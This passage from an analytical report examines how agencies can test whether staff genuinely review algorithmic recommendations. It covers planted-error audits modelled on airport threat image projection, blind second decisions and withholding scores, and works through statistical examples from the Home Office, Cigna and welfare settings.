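The Home Office disputes that its officials simply follow the tool. It told the data protection regulator that it sets no targets for acceptances and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in a separate casework system. The department also checks random samples of its data and rules every year, but as it describes them, these checks test the tool, not the people reviewing its output.

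The separate step counts in the department's favour because it gives officials another chance to stop and may eventually make accepting a recommendation more work than rejecting it. It would also allow a useful comparison between acceptances and actions. If officials accepted 940 recommendations but entered only 700 actions, many of the acceptances would not have been real agreement.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not assess how well officials reviewed recommendations. Privacy International raised that issue in a complaint to the ICO in August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) calls IPIC's features "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. The documents are good evidence of how the interface works, but they don't show how many bad recommendations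 officials accept because of it.

The complaint also covers a second tool, used in reviews of GPS tags on people released on immigration bail. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation on the type of device, but an automatic "harm score" sets how long the person must wear it. An agreement rate for that tool would not cover the length of tagging, because no one can reject the length the score sets.

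An agency could correct much of the imbalance by giving both choices the same time limit and asking for a reason in a random 5 percent of acceptances. With 940 acceptances, that would mean 47 short explanations. Officials would need to decide each case before learning whether the computer had selected it, or they might take more care over the selected cases alone.

### Reversals on appeal

Some decisions are reviewed a second time on appeal. The analyst calculates the share of decisions that people appeal and the share of those appeals that succeed. If reviewers are approving a faulty tool's output without checking it, many appeals should succeed.

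Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal health programme for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve care in advance. About 80 percent of the appealed refusals were later overturned, according to a congressional letter quoted by ProPublica, which means that appeals overturned about 16 percent of all refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 16 percent, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 96 percent, if every unappealed refusal was wrong. These figures do not cover PxDx, which deals with bills for care that patients have already received, but they show how uncertain an error rate estimated from appeals can be.

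Appeals would be even less informative about PxDx. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal. With the same success rate, and again assuming that every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent.

A high reversal rate can also have innocent causes. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they often send documents that the first reviewer never had. An analyst should therefore separately count the appeals that succeeded on the original file alone.

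Low reversal rates are not conclusive either, because the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The original decision would have looked sound if only internal appeals had been counted. Appeals also fail to reveal errors in a person's favour, since nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received.

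### Case files and required evidence

If the policy requires particular evidence, an auditor can check a random sample of files for it. For a facial recognition arrest, that would be evidence independent of the match and dated before the arrest. The audit in Detroit's settlement took this approach, which is the most direct of these checks because it tests whether the system was used in its documented role.

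A sample of 100 files can give a useful estimate. If 30 of them lack the evidence, the true share is probably between about 21 and 39 percent. It is easier to read too much into a sample with no deficient files. If 5 percent of all files were deficient, an auditor who checked 60 would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding none (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

An officer may have made the check without recording it, or stored the record elsewhere, so the auditor should ask before counting a file as deficient. The officer's memory alone is not enough evidence, because almost anyone would remember having done what the policy required. A file can also look complete when the check was inadequate, for instance if it counts a lineup identification that depended on the match.

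### What the logs leave out

A reviewer can have plenty of time, read every page, write a specific reason and still be unable to recognise a wrong recommendation. Routine records are much better at revealing a lack of effort than a lack of ability. To estimate what share of wrong recommendations reviewers catch, an agency usually needs another method, such as deliberately inserting some into their caseload.

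Logs that show no AI use are weak evidence that staff are not using it, because some use leaves no log. The leaders of West Midlands Police could not have found the Copilot search in the records of an approved system, because they had not approved one. An employer can look for visits to chatbot sites on its own computers, but a caseworker can photograph a file with a phone and ask a chatbot for a summary. The case system would then show that the file had been open for a plausible eight minutes.

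Logs also don't record conversations. If a colleague mentions a family's score to the reviewer, the score may shape the decision even though the log shows that the reviewer never opened it.

### When staff know what managers count

Staff usually find out what managers measure and change their behavior to match. A minimum review time encourages them to leave files open while they do something else. A minimum override rate encourages them to overturn a few harmless recommendations at the end of the month, which adds errors without catching many. Managers can manipulate the numbers too, for instance by conceding strong appeals informally before anyone records a reversal.

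Targets can also encourage the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Its early 2022 dashboards also listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a decision on care that needed advance approval, according to a ProPublica and Capitol Forum article that PNHP reposted. Some doctors objected that they could not do the cases properly in that time. When staff work under such a target, a short review may be better evidence about the managers than about the person who signed.

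Some measures are easier for staff to fake than others. Leaving a file open takes no effort, and a chatbot can supply varied reasons in seconds. To fake a response to hospital letters, a reviewer would have to find the letters and override the tool in the right cases, which is most of what the agency wanted. Reviewers could still learn to look only for letters, so the agency should change the fact it tests from time to time.

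It also helps to keep at least one measure out of performance reviews and compare it with the one staff are trying to meet. Suppose an office introduces a five-minute minimum, and the median review time rises from one minute to just over five. If reviewers now override the tool more often when the file contains a hospital letter, they are probably reading more. If the letters make as little difference as before, reviewers probably spent most of the extra four minutes on something else.

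## Detecting nominal oversight with planted errors and blind reviews

To calculate a detection rate, an agency has to know how many of the tool's recommendations were wrong, but it usually knows only about the errors that someone corrected. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations in a year and reviewers correct 40 errors. They caught 80 percent of the errors if the tool made 50, but only 10 percent if it made 400. The log would look the same in both cases because it records a missed error as an ordinary approval.

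To detect nominal oversight without waiting for an accident like Allegheny County's software fault, an agency has to intervene in the review process. It can plant wrong outputs, have a second person decide cases without seeing the system's output, withhold the output in a random share of cases, or record the reviewer's view before showing the output.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports routinely plant errors through *threat image projection*. As a passenger's bag goes through the X-ray machine, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system records each projection as a hit or a miss, and European Union rules require extra training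 for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections (false items that software adds to scans) seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Projections appeared in 2.9 percent of scans. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found the item in 79 percent of the 1,184 tests analysed. Screeners whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

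The projections therefore measure a real skill but overstate it. Hit rates were higher on projections than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 percent of the projected items would probably find a smaller share of real ones. The system also could not measure false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Some systems for checked baggage can measure them by inserting complete images of harmless bags.

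### Why people miss rare errors

In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1 percent of images contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Rare targets are harder to find. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

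Reading a case file is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. But a reviewer whose tool is wrong once in 200 cases also has little reason to keep looking, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves. The final decisions can still get better, because there are fewer errors to miss. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images contained a target, but only three if 1 percent did.

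Planting errors makes them more common, which can distort the measurement. If a tool is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases and an agency plants errors in another 2 percent, reviewers meet errors five times as often as before. They will probably catch a larger share of them than they would without the test. An agency can deal with this by planting errors permanently, so that reviewers always work under the test conditions.

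It is less certain that planting errors makes reviewers better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not produce a higher detection rate than having two people screen. Planted errors are therefore easier to justify for measuring review than for improving it.

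### Planting errors in a caseload

A welfare office could adapt the airport method as follows:

1. A test team collects closed cases with a clear right answer, such as ones that an appeal settled.
2. The team gives each case an invented identity. It attaches a wrong recommendation to some cases and a correct one to the others.
3. Software adds the cases to reviewers' queues at random and keeps a hidden list of them.
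4. Reviewers decide the cases as usual, and the software stops those decisions from taking effect.
5. The team compares how often reviewers overrode the wrong and the correct recommendations.

The test needs correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The wrong ones should resemble mistakes the tool really makes. A score that omits a family's earlier reports is easier to notice than one that gives them slightly too much weight, so the team should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of mistake.

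### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch none of 30 planted errors. If their true detection rate were *d*, they would miss all 30 with probability (1 − *d*)³⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The reviewers probably catch fewer than one in ten errors of this kind, so 30 cases are enough to detect review that almost never works.

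An office that catches only some of the planted errors is harder to judge. If reviewers catch 18 of the 30, their measured rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 77 percent, so they might miss more than half of all errors or catch three-quarters of them.

To tell whether an office catches closer to 50 or 80 percent of errors, the team can set a pass mark of 20 out of 30. An office with a true rate of 50 percent would pass by luck about 5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would fail about 3 percent of the time. Comparing two offices takes more cases because both results are uncertain. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 80 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each office needs about

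*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36 planted errors.

Judging individual reviewers takes many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a rough comparison of groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. Reaching that level took 159 projections per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number rose because most screeners' hit rates had moved close to the maximum, so their scores differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

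A reviewer who handles 400 cases a month, 1 percent of them with planted errors, would see four such errors a month and take more than three years to reach 159. Most agencies should therefore use planted errors to judge an office or a procedure, and spread them evenly among its reviewers.

### Blind second decisions

A blind second decision uses real cases, so the test team doesn't have to invent errors. The team takes a random sample of decided cases and removes the tool's output and the first reviewer's decision. Another qualified person then decides each case from the same file. If that person and the tool disagree, a panel settles the case without knowing which answer came from the tool.

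Suppose the second person disagrees with the tool in 60 of 300 cases, and the panel finds that the tool was wrong in 24 of them. If the first reviewers overrode six of those 24 recommendations, their measured detection rate is 25 percent, with a confidence interval from about 10 to 47 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample leaves out cases where the second person made the same error as the tool, and those errors are likely to be the hardest to notice.

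### Withholding the output

Withholding the tool's output in a random share of cases creates a small randomised trial within ordinary work. Suppose the tool recommends stopping benefits in 400 cases, and the software hides the recommendation from reviewers in a random 100 of them. Reviewers stop payments in 60 of those 100 cases (60 percent) and in 285 of the other 300 (95 percent). Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the rate of stopped payments by 35 percentage points.

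This strong influence could be good or bad, depending on how many of the additional stopped payments were justified. The agency would need evidence from appeals, later outcomes or a panel to find out. It can also use the cases with hidden recommendations to check whether staff are losing the ability to work without the tool.

### Recording the reviewer's first view

The agency can also make reviewers enter a provisional decision, which the software locks before revealing the output. The reviewer then makes a final decision. Comparing the two decisions can distinguish reviewers who cannot recognise an error from those who recognise it and defer to the output anyway.

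Suppose reviewers' provisional yes/no decisions differ from the tool's in 80 of 500 cases. A panel finds that the tool was right in 50 of the 80 and the reviewer in 30. After seeing the output, reviewers switch to the tool's answer in 48 of the 50 cases where it was right and in 24 of the 30 where it was wrong. The tool has improved decisions overall, but reviewers have abandoned four-fifths of their correct decisions that differed from the tool's. Managers should find out why reviewers gave way. One possible reason is that an override requires an explanation, and more training in reading files would not help much with that kind of problem.

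Asking reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the tool's output can itself make them check more carefully, so the results may not apply to an office that doesn't ask for one. A hurried reviewer might also enter anything, knowing that the tool's answer will follow. To discourage this, the agency can withhold the output in a few random cases and let the provisional decision stand.

### Proposals for testing AI reviewers

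Several recent proposals would apply these methods to AI. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with empirical tests. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has been trained about automation bias, and an empirical test to measure whether the reviewer detects and corrects wrong outputs. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear.

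The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) presents threat image projection as a way to keep people alert while they oversee automated decisions. For tasks without time pressure, it also suggests blind second decisions and recording the reviewer's view first.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends running regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. It also lists the error detection rate as a possible performance indicator and recommends periodically testing staff without the system. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but it is not a formal test of compliance.

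Kasneci and Kasneci call for "explicit tests of reviewing power" and suggest the detection rate for planted errors as one indicator. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option, in which someone would supply deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The wording is ambiguous, but the aim may be to test whether reviewers stand by a correct objection.

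These are only recommendations, and airports remain the best example of planted errors in actual use. Public agencies have tried the other methods in research studies. Dane County's court and a Colorado child welfare office withheld scores at random, and caseworkers in Fribourg recorded their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments close to a planted-error test with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that safeguard. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

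### Objections to testing reviewers

A planted error could hurt someone if it led to a real decision. Using closed cases with invented identities removes most of this risk because no real claimant is waiting for the result. The agency should also check each day that the software has blocked every test decision. The EDPS would allow planted errors only where they do not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work.

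This condition rules out live tests in some jobs. A detective who receives a false facial recognition match might arrest someone within hours, so police should run exercises on closed files instead. Officers would know it was an exercise and might be more careful than usual, a problem that has no complete remedy.

Withholding a useful score could also harm people, so the practice is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the score improves decisions. If the evidence becomes clear, the agency should either stop withholding the score or stop using it, depending on whether the score helps.

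Staff may learn to spot planted cases. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners found about a third of the projected images unrealistic. In a welfare office, the clue might be an outdated form or a person who does not appear in any other database. The test team can build cases from recent files and replace them regularly, as the airport did with at least 10 percent of its images each year. It can also ask reviewers to guess which cases were tests. If they do no better than chance, the cases are realistic enough.

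Immediate feedback may also lead a screener who has only ever seen projected threats to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no projection is present. An office could avoid this by giving reviewers their results once a month.

Secret tests are unacceptable for judges. A false score in a live case would deceive the court and both parties, and an official who graded judges on their responses could influence their later decisions. No remedy would make this compatible with judicial independence. A judicial training body could instead invite judges to decide closed cases, some with false scores, and publish only the group's results. Courts can also agree to openly withhold scores in randomly chosen cases.

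Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical testing is expensive and requires expertise. If a file takes eight minutes to read, reviewing 30 planted errors and 30 correct recommendations takes eight hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing them. Blind second decisions on 300 cases take 40 hours before the panel meets. Agencies that use the same tool could share a set of test cases, and could start testing in the offices whose routine records look worst.

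Planted errors may also slow the work if reviewers become afraid of missing anything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by grading the answers themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Staff who respond to planted errors by doing the work themselves would lose the time the tool was supposed to save. Managers can reduce the problem by telling staff which mistakes matter most and planting mainly those.

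Where competent people disagree about what counts as an error, an agency cannot measure how often reviewers catch errors. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness, for example, has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. An agency can still plant factual errors, such as another person's criminal record or a citation to a case that does not exist, but these test whether reviewers check facts, not whether they weigh them well. Blind second decisions can show how much reviewers differ in their judgments, and withholding the tool's output can show how much it influences them.

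### Who should run the tests

The people who run the tests should not benefit from a good result. A manager who has promised the public effective oversight may choose easy errors, and so may the company that sold the tool. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes the company's more than 20 years of support for a regulated national cabin baggage programme in the UK, which includes creating and managing the test images. An inspectorate or data protection authority could similarly maintain test cases for agencies with comparable tools. An agency's internal audit unit could then run the tests, and an outside auditor could check the raw results.

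Managers should see results for the office as a whole, and individual results should go only to the reviewer concerned, for training. If staff miss errors because they have three minutes for a file that takes eight to read, disciplining them would not fix the cause. The EDPS checklist recommends that failures lead to a review of the whole system, "not scapegoating".

### When to reclassify the tool as the decision-maker

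According to Data Protection Report, the ICO's 2019 advice was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. A planted-error test can provide evidence of whether they do, but the organisation still has to decide what counts as failing the test.

The organisation should choose a minimum detection rate before the test, based on how much harm a missed error would cause. If the whole confidence interval falls below that minimum, it should treat the tool as the decision-maker. With a minimum of 50 percent, catching none of 30 errors is a clear failure. Catching 18 is inconclusive, because the interval of 41 to 77 percent includes the minimum. The organisation should then give reviewers more time or better information and test them again with more cases.

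Reviewers should also override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, which Office B in the earlier comparison barely did. If reviewers override four of 30 wrong recommendations and two of 30 correct ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. The organisation claims that its staff can catch errors, so it should have to produce enough evidence to rule that out.

An average across all decisions can hide a group that nobody really reviews, such as the rejections of "red" candidates in the ICO's recruitment example, so an employer should plant strong candidates with red ratings. If managers reject them without noticing the mistake, the employer should reclassify the rejections of red candidates, even if managers review green candidates properly.

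A failed test does not by itself settle whether human review counts as meaningful involvement in law. A court could decide that it does if reviewers read every file carefully but were unable to recognise the tool's mistakes. Even so, the organisation should stop telling people that human review protects them from those mistakes.

In the UK, an organisation that reclassifies its decisions as solely automated must also provide the safeguards for such decisions, including human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns that this intervention cannot be "tokenistic" either, so the organisation should not send complaints to the reviewers who failed the test while they still work under the same conditions.

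The tool must also be accurate enough to decide without effective review. If it isn't, the organisation should withdraw it, because reclassifying it would describe the process more accurately but leave the wrong decisions in place. Similarly, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, organisations should not put it into use until they have fixed the underlying problems.
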